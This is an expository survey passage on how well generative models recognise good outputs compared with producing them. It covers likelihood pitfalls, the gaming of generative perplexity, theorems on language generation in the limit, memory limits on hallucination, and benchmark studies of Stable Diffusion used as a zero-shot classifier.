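*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that likelihood is also a poor measure of generation quality. Its simplest example is a lookup table that stores its training pictures and outputs one at random. The samples are real photographs, but the model assigns zero probability to any picture it hasn't stored.

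If the lookup table also stores each picture's caption, it generates with perfect text-image alignment for those captions. But its total variation distance from the true distribution is close to 1, because nearly all possible pictures are missing, so the bound from Bayes' rule is uninformative. For a new picture, the rule gives 0/0. Theis and colleagues consider a version with imperceptible noise around each stored picture, which makes the ratio well defined. The model then chooses the caption of the stored picture closest to the new one pixel by pixel. This criterion is fragile, since in one of their examples, shifting a CIFAR-10 picture by two pixels changed its nearest neighbour among 50,000. The table generates well and discriminates badly because it is far from the true distribution, and you can't tell this from its samples.

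For the opposite case, Theis and colleagues mix an excellent model p with a useless one q, such as white noise, in the proportions 0.01p + 0.99q. Of the mixture's samples, 99% are noise. But it gives every picture at least 1% of the probability that p does, so the log-likelihood falls by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Likelihoods of rival CIFAR-10 models can differ by thousands. Classification hardly suffers either. In the mixture's verdict on a picture x, the verdict of p has the weight

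α = 1 / (1 + 99·q(x)/p(x))

For a real photograph, p(x) is so much larger than q(x) that α is practically 1. A model can therefore be an excellent classifier while almost everything it generates is worthless.

The same trick works with the lookup table in place of the noise. If p is a poor classifier, a mixture of 1% p and 99% lookup table would produce realistic samples almost every time. It would still classify new pictures as p does, because the table gives those pictures almost no probability.

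Real models, trained in the ordinary way, also fail at a discriminative task that seems easier, which is to recognise whether a picture is of the kind they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and then computed likelihoods for photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 test pictures averaged 3.464 bits per colour value and the house numbers only 2.389, where fewer bits means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 colour values in a picture, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of pictures unlike anything in the training data. Two other types of generative model behaved in the same way, as did models trained on faces or clothing. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures.

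Yet the samples from Glow looked like CIFAR-10 and not like house numbers. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how this is possible. Its single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it because sequences with about 600 heads are so much more numerous. Sampling depends on the total probability of a region, while a likelihood readout gives the density at one point. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) builds a detector on this distinction and finds that it too fails on some pairs of datasets. On faces and CIFAR-10, the overlap was worse for Glow than for the two other types of model, so the failure depends partly on the model. These results are consistent with the argument from Bayes' rule, which compares captions for a picture from the true distribution and doesn't require p(x) to be low anywhere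 in particular.

In text, the same weakness shows up in a common measure of generation quality. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage in parallel instead of writing it token by token, which makes their likelihoods intractable. Researchers therefore score the samples with another language model, typically GPT-2 Large from 2019, and report generative perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower is supposed to be better. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) notes that low values go with greater perceived fluency but that repetitive text can also score well, so it also reports the variety of tokens within each sample.

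*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) showed that this check isn't enough. Its "Periodic-400" sampler lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages in order, over and over, starting with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "a". Its output has a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text, 20.7 for Plaid, one of the best diffusion models tested, and 35.3 for an ordinary language model trained for comparison. Its tokens are also more varied than those of real text. In a collection of news sentences, a list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, far better than the 56.9 of the real sentences. Presumably the repetition helps, since the web sample is 1,024 tokens long and a scorer can predict the second pass through the list from the first.

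The formula shows why the measure permits this. If G is the distribution of the samples and R that of the scorer, the logarithm of the perplexity, times the number of tokens, is

H(G) + KL(G‖R)

where H(G) is the entropy, or diversity, of the samples. A sampler can lower the total by matching the scorer or by becoming less diverse, and the minimum is to output the scorer's single most likely text every time. Even a perfect copy of the scorer would do worse than that.

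GPT-2 Large can write grammatical English, but it assigns a list of common words almost as high a likelihood as an article. Prompting models to judge text worked better. When Franca and Tong asked four language models which of two texts was better, three of them ranked all four of the paper's artificial samplers below every trained model. But a judge that sees one text at a time cannot detect that a sampler always produces the same text, and a sampler gets its highest average score by always repeating its highest-scoring text.

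### Generating without identifying

A generator can repeat itself and still produce only valid output, and theoretical computer scientists have shown how much easier generation becomes when validity is the only requirement. Their setting goes back to E. Mark Gold in 1967. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, and the learner knows a list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string. The learner never sees a string marked as invalid and gets no feedback.

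In Gold's task, identification in the limit, the learner names a language from the list after each example, and succeeds if it always names K from some point on. Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for simple kinds of language, and Dana Angluin later characterised the few kinds of list that allow it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, changed only the task. After each example the learner outputs a string it hasn't seen, and it succeeds if all its outputs from some point on belong to K. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm can check whether a string belongs to a particular candidate, but not whether it belongs to K.

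A family of languages, simplified from one of their examples, shows the difference. The strings are whole numbers, including negative ones. Language L₀ contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, L₁ starts at −1, and in general Lₛ contains every whole number from −s upwards. One more language, L∞, contains all whole numbers.

The learner can easily generate without mistakes by outputting a positive number larger than any it has seen, because that number is valid in every language on the list.

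No learner can always identify K. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses L₀. It then reveals −1 and continues with larger numbers until the learner guesses L₁, then reveals −2, and so on. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the adversary keeps revealing larger numbers forever, and the learner fails to identify K, which is the language of that stage. If the learner makes every expected guess, the adversary eventually reveals every integer, so K is L∞ and the learner has guessed a wrong language infinitely often.

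The learner can't reliably judge validity either. If it has seen nothing below −6, it can't tell whether −7 belongs to K. It could call a number valid only when the number is at least as large as the smallest example so far. For any one number, this rule eventually gives the right answer and doesn't change it afterward. But if K is L∞, the rule is wrong about infinitely many numbers at every step, even though the same learner has generated without error from the start. The argument from Bayes' rule doesn't apply because this generator produces only numbers that are valid under every candidate, rather than approximating the distribution of examples.

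When the list is finite, identification in the limit is always possible, but it is still harder than generation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the language of all strings with the language of all strings of even length. A learner that outputs new strings of even length is right in both cases. But it can't tell which language it faces until it sees a string of odd length, and however many even-length examples it has seen, an odd-length one may still come.

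### Validity against breadth

The safe learner in the number example never outputs a negative number, however many negative examples it sees. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm has a similar defect. At first it generates too broadly and outputs invalid strings, and it may later restrict itself to sparser and sparser subsets of K. They compare the early phase to hallucination and the later one to mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture.

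Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a model could avoid both, so that the set of strings it can output eventually contains every unseen string of K and nothing else. For a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, they proved that this is impossible for most lists of languages. We can check whether a next-token model could ever output a given string by looking at the probabilities of its tokens. If the model's range matched K exactly, that check would test whether a string is valid, and the learner could use it to identify K. In the number example, it would only have to find the lowest number in the model's range. So generation does imply discrimination here if generation means covering everything valid, which is why such generation is usually impossible.

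Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that a learner can achieve both validity and breadth, for any countable list, if it also sees invalid strings labelled as such. With numbers, the lowest valid example and the highest invalid one would eventually be neighbours. The researchers suggest that human feedback after pretraining may be important because it supplies these negative examples.

Kleinberg and Wei used a weaker measure of breadth, the fraction of K that a learner outputs over the whole run rather than what its range contains at any moment. They found an algorithm that reaches one half for every countable list. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the learner is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which can make up the other half of K.

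*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) relaxes validity instead. It lets the learner make errors forever, provided that the long-run share of steps with an error is at most β. For every β above zero, there is a collection of languages that a learner can generate from at rate β but not at any lower rate. Even β = 0, which permits infinitely many errors if their share of steps falls to zero, makes it possible to generate from some collections that can't be generated from with only finitely many errors. There is also a collection for which the adversary can prevent any given learner from ever producing a valid string. For some collections, the limit on breadth is the same at every error rate.

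This hierarchy must consist of uncountable collections, since every countable one permits generation with finitely many errors. The languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable collection, so the hierarchy doesn't imply that a practical system needs to hallucinate. Rare errors can still help a learner cover the whole language when the list is countable. In the number example, the learner could output −k at step k² whenever that number is still unseen, and at every other step output the smallest non-negative number that neither it nor the adversary has named. Every valid number then turns up eventually, from the adversary or the learner. The learner makes at most 100 errors in 10,000 steps, and its error rate keeps falling towards zero, although it never learns which language it faces.

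All of this depends on the learner's freedom to choose what to output. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) removes that freedom by making the learner choose between two ready-made models. One outputs numbers drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 0.5, and the other from the interval between 0.5 and 1. The adversary makes every number in one interval true but only a large finite set of numbers in the other, and draws half the training examples from each interval. The finite set is so large that repeats are unlikely, so the two halves look alike and the learner can do little better than guess, however many examples it sees. The wrong choice produces falsehoods with probability 1. One of the two models is nearly flawless, but the learner can't tell which from true examples alone. The paper also shows that a learner can generalise without hallucinating if it may build its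 own model and knows that the set of true statements has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension).

### When checking is cheaper than producing

So far we have assumed that the learner has unlimited computation. Real models don't, and the limits can favour either ability. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding the factors of 8,051 by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions. With numbers of several hundred digits, the multiplication is still instant, while no known method for ordinary computers can factor a well-chosen number in a practical time, though nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. A system could therefore check proposed factors perfectly but be unable to produce any.

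The same arithmetic can also make generating easier than discriminating. Multiplying two large primes produces a number with exactly two prime factors, but nobody knows a fast way to tell from the number alone whether it has two large prime factors or three. So a short program can generate unlimited valid examples and recognise them no better than by guessing. Bayes' rule specifies the right verdict, but not how much computation it takes to reach it.

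Checking a correct answer is easy when it comes with short, conclusive evidence, such as a number's factors or a formal proof. It is harder when the claim covers a vast number of cases. Confirming that a program is safe takes more than any single successful run, though one input that crashes it is enough to refute the claim. Open-ended plans are harder still to check. To decide whether a plan for a company or a city serves the intentions of the people who asked for it, which is alignment in the broad sense, a judge must predict the plan's consequences and compare it with alternatives. That can take as much knowledge as writing a good plan, and sometimes the judge can't know until the plan has been carried out.

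Even a perfect checker may test for the wrong property. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) study systems that generate mathematics and submit it to a proof checker, which certifies that a theorem follows from the axioms, not that it is worth knowing. To illustrate this, they had a script generate and verify an identity that involves the gamma function, the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function but reduces to 1 + 1 = 2.

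Their model extends the setting of Kleinberg and Mullainathan. The generator can test whether any statement is valid, but it learns which statements are valuable only from examples, the existing literature. They prove that the checker turns the unavoidable errors from false statements into trivial ones, but doesn't enlarge the class of problems in which a generator can eventually produce all the unseen valuable statements and nothing else. For one worst-case family, they also calculate the trade-off between avoiding trivial statements and covering valuable ones. If the literature contains a fraction α of the valuable statements, a generator that emits only finitely many trivial statements can cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones. If it may emit infinitely many trivial statements, even at a rate that falls to zero, the limit rises to 1 − α/2. With α = 0.2, the limit rises from 10% to 90%.

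### The price of limited memory

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only judge them by remembering them. The Is-It-Valid theorem traces errors about such facts to gaps in the training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that a model with limited memory makes errors even with optimal use of its memory, and even if it has seen every fact.

They treat the problem as membership testing. There is a large universe of plausible claims, of which n are facts. The model stores some information about the facts and then gives any claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be one of them. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores for facts and μ_N the distribution for all other claims. If facts are a vanishingly small share of the universe, the memory that the model needs is, to leading order,

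n · KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits

and Guo and Li prove that this amount is both necessary and sufficient. Suppose the model accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the other claims. The divergence is then log₂(1/ε). At ε = 1% the cost is about 6.6 bits per fact, at 0.1% about 10 bits, and at one in a million about 20 bits. As ε goes to zero, the cost grows without limit.

Letting the model forget some facts saves surprisingly little memory. If it may reject 10% of the facts, the memory needed at ε = 1% falls only from 6.6 to about 5.5 bits per fact. If it must never accept a false claim, the formula requires infinite memory unless the model forgets practically everything. In a finite universe the requirement is finite, but it grows with the number of plausible claims. When training uses a logarithmic loss, as is usual, the best use of limited memory is to give every fact high confidence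 and split the other claims into two groups, one with a score of zero and one with exactly the same confidence as the facts. No cut-off on the score can separate that second group from the facts. Guo and Li observed this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in pretrained language models fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real ISBNs.

A model can have a low error rate in discrimination and still generate very poorly. Suppose a universe of a billion claims contains a million facts, and the model accepts every fact and 1% of the false claims (ε = 1%). On a test with equal numbers of facts and non-facts, the model is wrong only 0.5% of the time. But across the whole universe it accepts about 10 million false claims along with the million facts, so a generator that chose uniformly at random from the accepted claims would be wrong about 91% of the time.

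The limit applies to any score computed from the stored memory. Prompted judgement or a trained probe may extract more from that memory than a likelihood readout does, but neither can recover what the model never stored. A probe's training labels may add new information, and looking facts up in an outside source avoids the limit. The theorem also covers only arbitrary facts. When a pattern links the facts, the model can store the pattern instead.

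### Where each argument applies

The bits argument is strongest for pictures, where most of the detail is unrelated to the caption. A longer caption weakens it only a little: at an assumed 8 bits per word, a 20-word caption carries 160 bits, less than 2% of the bits needed to encode a 32-by-32 picture, and larger pictures contain far more detail. The argument is weak for short factual answers, where the answer to be judged is the whole output. It also assumes that the model has too little capacity or training to get everything right, since a model that reached the lowest possible loss would have learned the classes as well.

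The lookup table matters when people judge a generator by its samples alone, because memorised pictures look as good as new ones. Nalisnick and colleagues' result is about using likelihood as an absolute test of whether an item is familiar. It doesn't imply that the same model would choose badly between two captions for a familiar picture.

The theorems on generation in the limit assume an adversary, unlimited time and no invalid examples, so they don't cover a language model that has learned from people's corrections or from text that discusses mistakes. They do show that valid output alone is weak evidence that a model can recognise what is valid, particularly if the output comes from a narrow, safe range.

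For short answers about arbitrary facts, limited memory is the more relevant constraint. It worsens both generation and discrimination, because a model may also write the false claims it can't reject. Easy checking helps only where a short check exists and the model carries it out. Multiplication is easy, for example, but that doesn't help a model that judges two large factors correct without multiplying them.

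## Do image generators recognise what they can draw?

Stable Diffusion can act as a classifier, even though it can't answer questions about a picture. The network that removes noise when the model draws can also roughly estimate how likely any picture is given any caption. Researchers call an image generator used this way a diffusion classifier. Because it needs no further training, researchers can use it to compare drawing and recognition within one model. The paper on the generative AI paradox instead compared image generators with separate classifiers. Alignment here means text-image alignment, or how well a picture matches its caption.

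### From noise to a verdict

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes random noise into a picture, and the model has to predict that noise, given the caption. To draw, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) both use the noise-prediction task to test whether a model can classify pictures.

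1. Take a picture x and a list of candidate captions.
2. Pick a noise level t between 1 and 1,000 and some random noise ε, and mix them with the picture: x_t = √ᾱ_t·x + √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε. The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, so x_t ranges from a nearly clean picture to nearly pure noise.
3. Run the network on x_t once for each caption c, which gives a prediction of the noise, ε̂(x_t, t, c).
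4. Record the squared error of each prediction, ‖ε − ε̂‖².
5. Repeat with many noise levels and samples of noise, and choose the caption with the smallest average error.

Here are some invented numbers for the picture of a blue bird and a brown bowl.

| Noise level t | Error with "A blue bird and a brown bowl" | Error with "A brown bird and a blue bowl" | Advantage of the right caption |
|---|---|---|---|
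| 100 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.000 |
| 500 | 0.251 | 0.263 | 0.012 |
| 700 | 0.118 | 0.127 | 0.009 |
| 950 | 0.021 | 0.020 | −0.001 |
| Average | 0.3255 | 0.3305 | 0.005 |

The right caption has the lowest error, but only by a small margin. The errors differ far more between rows than between captions, so a classifier that drew separate noise for each caption would mostly measure differences in the noise. Li and colleagues saw this with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog. The error varied widely with the noise, but the difference in error between the captions "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier. Both papers therefore use the same noise for every caption.

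The errors are connected to likelihood through the way the model draws. The probability p(x | c) adds up every path from pure noise to the picture x, which is too much to compute. But each step of a path is a Gaussian, whose log-probability is a constant minus a weighted squared distance. A standard inequality then gives, apart from one small term,

log p(x | c) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t · E‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, c)‖²

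where C doesn't depend on the caption and the weights w_t come from the noise schedule. The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound. Li and colleagues set every weight to 1, as is usual in training, and use the bound in place of the likelihood. If all captions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule becomes

p(c | x) ≈ exp(−error of c) / Σ exp(−error of c′)

with the sum over all the captions c′. A diffusion classifier is therefore a likelihood readout, but an approximate one. The true log-likelihood can exceed the bound by more for one caption than for another, and the equal weights are a convenience. A wrong verdict could therefore come from the approximation even if the model's true likelihoods are in the right order.

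Early results were encouraging. Clark and Jaini compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Google's Imagen with CLIP, a purely discriminative OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions and cannot draw. The generators were roughly competitive with CLIP across a range of datasets. On pictures whose texture conflicts with the shape of the object, Imagen made less than half as many errors as CLIP. The generators could sometimes tell which attribute belonged to which object, which CLIP could not. Li and colleagues found that generators still trailed discriminative models in ordinary recognition but beat CLIP-style models on Winoground, a test with caption pairs such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

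These classifiers are slow. With Stable Diffusion, Li and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to classify one photograph among 1,000 classes, even after dropping unlikely classes early. Clark and Jaini found that only Imagen's first network, which generates images at 64 by 64 pixels, was useful as a classifier. The networks that enlarge those images rely so heavily on the small version that the prompt makes almost no visible difference. They make a picture look better without helping to judge whether a caption fits it, much as the argument about bits would suggest.

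### Choosing a picture for a caption

The same errors are much less useful for choosing among pictures. In *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to pick the picture with the smallest error for a given caption, and it did no better than chance. The error depended almost entirely on how easy the picture was to denoise, so a plain or familiar picture was chosen regardless of the caption.

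Each Winoground item has two pictures and two captions. The model must choose the right picture for each caption and gets credit only if both choices are correct, so guessing would score 25%. If one picture has the smaller error for both captions, the model picks it both times and gets no credit for the item. Rambhatla and Misra (2023), in *SelfEval*, report a score of exactly zero for Li and colleagues' method, although the same generator scored 34% at choosing captions.

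Krojer and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the error that the model makes with no caption at all, and to choose the picture with the smallest value of

error(x, c) − error(x, no caption)

If the errors are treated as negative log-likelihoods, this means choosing the picture with the largest log p(x | c) − log p(x). By Bayes' rule that equals log p(c | x) − log p(c), which measures how strongly each picture suggests the caption, regardless of how likely the picture itself is. In one example, the wrong photograph had the smaller error, but adding the caption reduced the error more for the right one. With this correction, Stable Diffusion was competitive with CLIP on many of the seven tasks assembled for the paper. At least some of the chance-level results were therefore due to the readout rather than to gaps in what the model had learned.

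Rambhatla and Misra estimated the likelihood step by step along the denoising path instead of averaging separate errors. That raised the Winoground image score from zero to 7.25% for the same generator, and their best generator reached 14%. They call this competitive, which is true relative to the CLIP models they tested (8% and 12.75%), but all these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing.

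### Do better classifiers draw better pictures?

Rambhatla and Misra mainly wanted to rank generators without using people or a second model. If generators that recognise better also draw better, people should prefer the pictures from whichever generator is better at choosing captions. They compared four generators, two that worked on pixels and two that worked on compressed pictures (latents). In each pair, one generator used CLIP's text encoder to process prompts and the other used T5, a stronger language model.

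The recognition tests used real photographs and computer-drawn scenes to cover six tasks: matching attributes to objects, colour, counting, shape, spatial relations, and spotting the caption whose words were in the right order. Each score averages three samples of 1,000 examples. In a separate comparison, people looked at pictures that two generators had drawn from the same prompt and said which ones fit it, with 250 prompts per task. The table shows the votes that clearly favoured one generator alongside the recognition scores, for the five tasks where Rambhatla and Misra list both.

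| Task (chance score) | Pixel models, votes for CLIP : T5 | Pixel models, recognition | Latent models, votes for CLIP : T5 | Latent models, recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding (50%) | 24 : 117 | 50.4% : 53.3% | 14 : 140 | 51.0% : 54.1% |
| Colour (25%) | 29 : 42 | 28.5% : 30.8% | 27 : 69 | 33.0% : 34.4% |
| Counting (25%) | 41 : 69 | 22.8% : 25.2% | 11 : 140 | 24.4% : 26.3% |
| Shape (33%) | 30 : 7 | 33.2% : 34.3% | 25 : 48 | 33.8% : 33.5% |
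| Spatial relations (25%) | 19 : 72 | 33.6% : 34.0% | 21 : 73 | 33.4% : 35.8% |

The generator with the better recognition score also won the human vote in eight of the ten comparisons, and both exceptions are on shape. Rambhatla and Misra conclude that their metric agrees well with human judgement. But CLIPScore, an older metric that uses CLIP to compare each generated picture with its prompt, also matches the vote in eight. People preferred the T5 generator in nine, so always choosing T5 would have matched the vote more often than either metric.

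The low scores are a more serious problem. In the latent models' counting test, people favoured the T5 generator by 140 votes to 11, yet one of the two generators scored above chance at recognition and the other below. On shape, all four generators scored within about a point of guessing. CLIP scored 91% on shape, 85% on colour and 68% on counting, so the answers are visible in the pictures. Sampling error on the difference between two scores is a little over one percentage point, so the three-point gaps on attribute binding are probably real, but the 0.4-point gap on spatial relations could easily be luck.

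Even the real gaps may come from the text encoder, which is the main difference between the generators in each pair and could help with both drawing and recognition. The latent model with CLIP's encoder also had different training data. Judging by the votes, T5 seems to make a large difference to drawing, but the recognition scores differ only slightly.

### A better generator with lower scores

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 Medium (SD1.5, SD2.0 and SD3-m). Each generator produced 2,212 pictures from the same prompts, and three people checked whether each picture was right. SD3-m clearly draws best. All three people approved 69% of its pictures, compared with 37% for SD2.0 and 32% for SD1.5.

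On ten existing benchmarks covering 33 tasks, the order was different. SD3-m chose the right caption 39% of the time on average, compared with 43% for the earlier versions. CLIP usually did better than any of them.

Position was an exception, because SD3-m recognised it better than the older versions did. VisMin is a benchmark of picture pairs that differ in one small respect, and a model has to match both pictures correctly, so guessing would score 25%. When the pictures differed in a spatial relation, SD3-m scored 44%, compared with 19% for SD1.5, 13% for SD2.0 and 9% at best for CLIP. When they differed in an object, SD3-m scored 46%, while the older versions scored about 80%. Yet SD3-m had drawn two requested objects correctly in 77% of its attempts, compared with 27% and 33% for the older versions. SD3-m had improved at both drawing the right objects and placing them, but only the improvement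 in placing them carried over to recognition.

Krojer and colleagues summarise their results as uneven progress across tasks, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 doing better than 1.5 overall. Jeong and colleagues, however, cite this earlier work as finding that more capable generators may discriminate worse. The comparison with SD3-m is much clearer evidence for such a reversal.

Jeong and colleagues also tested FLUX, a newer generator known for the quality of its pictures. It scored below SD3-m on 12 of 14 position tests and tied on the other two, and both models were poor at counting. However, FLUX is a distilled model, trained to imitate a larger one, and they caution that such models are hard to assess without the guidance they normally use when drawing. Their comparison of SD3 with another distilled model, SD3.5 Large Turbo, is harder to use, because they write that the distilled model did much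 worse, but their table, as labelled, mostly shows the opposite. Outsiders can't run the test on many commercial generators, because it needs the model's noise predictions, which the developers don't release.

### Pictures the model drew itself

SD3-m tends to draw glossy pictures with large, centred objects, which look little like the benchmark photographs and computer-drawn scenes. Perhaps it can interpret the captions but makes errors because the pictures are unfamiliar. To test this, Jeong and colleagues built Self-Bench from the 2,212 pictures that each generator had drawn. For each picture, the diffusion classifier has to pick out the original prompt from among alternatives. If the prompt was "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", the alternatives replace "left of" with "right of", "above" and "below".

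For each generator, the table shows the share of its pictures that all three people approved and how often the generator recognised the prompt for an approved picture.

| Task (number of captions) | SD1.5, drawn right / recognised | SD2.0, drawn right / recognised | SD3-m, drawn right / recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object (80) | 85% / 100% | 85% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| Colours (10) | 58% / 98% | 70% / 98% | 84% / 98% |
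| Two objects (101) | 27% / 90% | 33% / 98% | 77% / 98% |
| Counting (4) | 31% / 76% | 35% / 95% | 72% / 91% |
| Colour attribution (up to 100) | 4.5% / 83% | 9% / 88% | 63% / 95% |
| Position (4) | 1.5% / 67% | 4.8% / 84% | 28% / 89% |

Jeong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between the two abilities. They don't say how many points they used, but the 18 pairs of scores in this table give the same figure. Those pairs come from only three generators, each tested on six tasks, and much of the correlation comes from differences in task difficulty. Position is hard for every generator to draw and recognise, while single objects are easy. Averaging the scores across generators leaves one point per task, and these six points correlate at about 0.91. Subtracting each task's average from its scores, which removes the differences in difficulty, lowers the correlation from 0.77 to about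 0.53.

Some link may remain after that, but it isn't steady. From SD1.5 to SD2.0, average drawing accuracy across the six tasks rose by 5 points and recognition by 8. From SD2.0 to SD3-m, drawing rose by 31 points and recognition by only 1, although recognition had little room left to improve. Some cells also contain very few pictures. SD1.5 drew only six acceptable position pictures, so its 67% is four out of six.

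Testing a generator on its own pictures also makes recognition too easy. The model uses the same probabilities to generate a picture and to classify it, as with likelihood readouts of a language model's own answers, so the classifier can identify the prompt even if the picture doesn't show what the prompt describes. Jeong and colleagues reply that their classifiers must do more than identify the prompt, because they did better on approved pictures than on all pictures. That is a fair point, but the classifiers also scored high on the rejected pictures.

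SD2.0's position pictures are the clearest case. People approved only 19 of 400, but SD2.0, used as a classifier, matched 63% of all 400 to their original prompts. By subtraction, it matched about 62% of the rejected pictures, when guessing would give 25%. On the same 400 pictures, SD1.5 scored 28% and SD3-m 30%, so they got almost nothing from whatever SD2.0 was using to find the prompt.

On colour attribution prompts such as "a red dog and a yellow cat", SD3-m matched about 84% of the pictures that people had rejected to their original prompts. On two-object prompts, it did so for 98% of both approved and rejected pictures. Some of the rejected pictures were only ambiguous, and the test has no "none of these" option, so the original prompt may sometimes have been the best available answer. Still, a generator that so often matches its failures to the prompt would be little use for catching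 them. Self-Bench therefore gives little support to the claim that a model can tell its good outputs from its bad ones.

### Missing knowledge or a bad readout?

Accuracy fell when the generators judged one another's pictures, even when people had approved those pictures. SD3-m scored 98% on its own two-object pictures, but 57% on SD1.5's and 63% on SD2.0's. In colour attribution it fell from 95% to 56% and 53%. The older generators did better on SD3-m's two-object pictures, scoring 88% and 92%, but on its 113 approved position pictures they scored only 30% and 34%, not far above chance.

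Missing knowledge would explain the older generators' position scores well. They almost never drew the requested position correctly, so there is little reason to expect them to recognise it. It is a less natural explanation for SD3-m, which can draw a requested pair of objects 77% of the time and so has presumably learned something about what the objects look like.

Changing the readout can greatly affect the scores. Shrinking SD3-m's own pictures before the test lowered its counting accuracy from 96% to 58%, although the number of objects stayed the same. Jeong and colleagues also tried Discffusion, a method that scores a caption by the model's attention between words and parts of the picture. On a test of picking the version of a photograph's caption with its words in the right order, SD1.5 scored 32% with noise errors and 85% with attention, where chance is 20%. But on VisMin's attribute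 test, using attention lowered SD1.5's score from 73% to 58%.

In the most informative experiment, Jeong and colleagues vary how much noise SD3-m adds to a picture before removing it with a right or wrong caption as the guide. With little noise, the result looks the same under either caption. With a lot of noise, the caption has a strong effect, but the model replaces the original picture. The model keeps the picture and makes edits that reflect the caption only at intermediate levels, roughly 73% to 93% of the way to pure noise in their example. In the toy table, the rows for t = 100 and t = 950 represent the uninformative levels, which a plain average counts as much as the useful ones.

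They therefore replaced the plain average with a weighted one, with weights that followed a cubic polynomial. They fitted its four coefficients on 5% of a benchmark's labelled examples, used another 5% for validation, and tested on the rest. On a CLEVR test of which colour belongs to which shape in computer-drawn scenes, SD3-m's score rose from 63% to 98%. On WhatsUp A, which uses photographs of household objects in different positions, its score rose from 30% to 42%. With reweighting, SD3-m beat both older generators on the benchmarks they tried. The older generators gained much less from reweighting.

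The CLEVR result is strong evidence that the earlier failure was in the readout. The four coefficients are applied in the same way to every picture and caption, so they can't supply information about which colour belongs to which shape. They can only select noise levels where the model's predictions already depend on the answer. SD3-m's predictions therefore already contained the information, but taking a plain average obscured it.

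Reweighting did not repair every failure. On the counting test in SPEC, another of the ten benchmarks, it added only about 5 points to SD3-m's score of roughly 19%, whereas the best CLIP-type model scored 47%. The 42% on WhatsUp A is still poor, since guessing gives 25%. Neither result proves that the knowledge is missing, because a readout other than this reweighting might recover it.

Larger recoveries on Self-Bench call for more caution. Jeong and colleagues report that fitting a separate weight for each noise level raised SD3-m's accuracy on other generators' position pictures from 33% to 95%. They call this an upper bound because they fitted the weights on the same pictures they scored. There were also just 25 pictures if they used only approved ones, as in most of their analysis.

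SD3-m may have needed reweighting because the benchmark pictures differ in style from the ones it draws. Across seven benchmarks, reweighting tended to help more when the benchmark pictures differed more from those SD3-m drew for the same captions. Jeong and colleagues suggest that SD3-m learned from a smaller, more carefully filtered set of pictures than its predecessors. But teaching it a special word for each benchmark's style barely helped on WhatsUp A (27% to 29%) and slightly hurt on CLEVR (59% to 57%). Using only the higher half of the noise levels, without fitting weights, didn't help on CLEVR either. The large gains required labelled examples from each task, so a reweighted diffusion classifier is closer to a very small trained probe than to a pure likelihood readout.

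No single weighting of the noise levels seems to suit every task. Li and colleagues found that departing from equal weights lowered accuracy. Clark and Jaini preferred exp(−7t), where t runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise, but they applied it to the error in the reconstructed picture, not the error in the noise. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), a study of bias built on Stable Diffusion 2, uses only levels 800 to 999 for tasks about attributes. When Jeong and colleagues compared equal weights with exp(−7t) on CLEVR colour binding, the choice changed which generator came first. With equal weights, SD2.0 scored 82%, SD1.5 67% and SD3-m 60%. With exp(−7t), SD3-m scored 75%, SD2.0 74% and SD1.5 70%.

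## Do language models recognise good answers as well as they write them?

Researchers can ask a language model about an answer it has written, whereas with image generators they have to infer the model's judgement from noise errors. Most of the studies below use prompted judgement. Alignment here is meant broadly, mainly as whether answers are what people want. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used models that developers have long since replaced, so their scores are out of date. Their designs are still worth knowing because the studies define recognising a good answer differently.

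### Asking a model whether it is right

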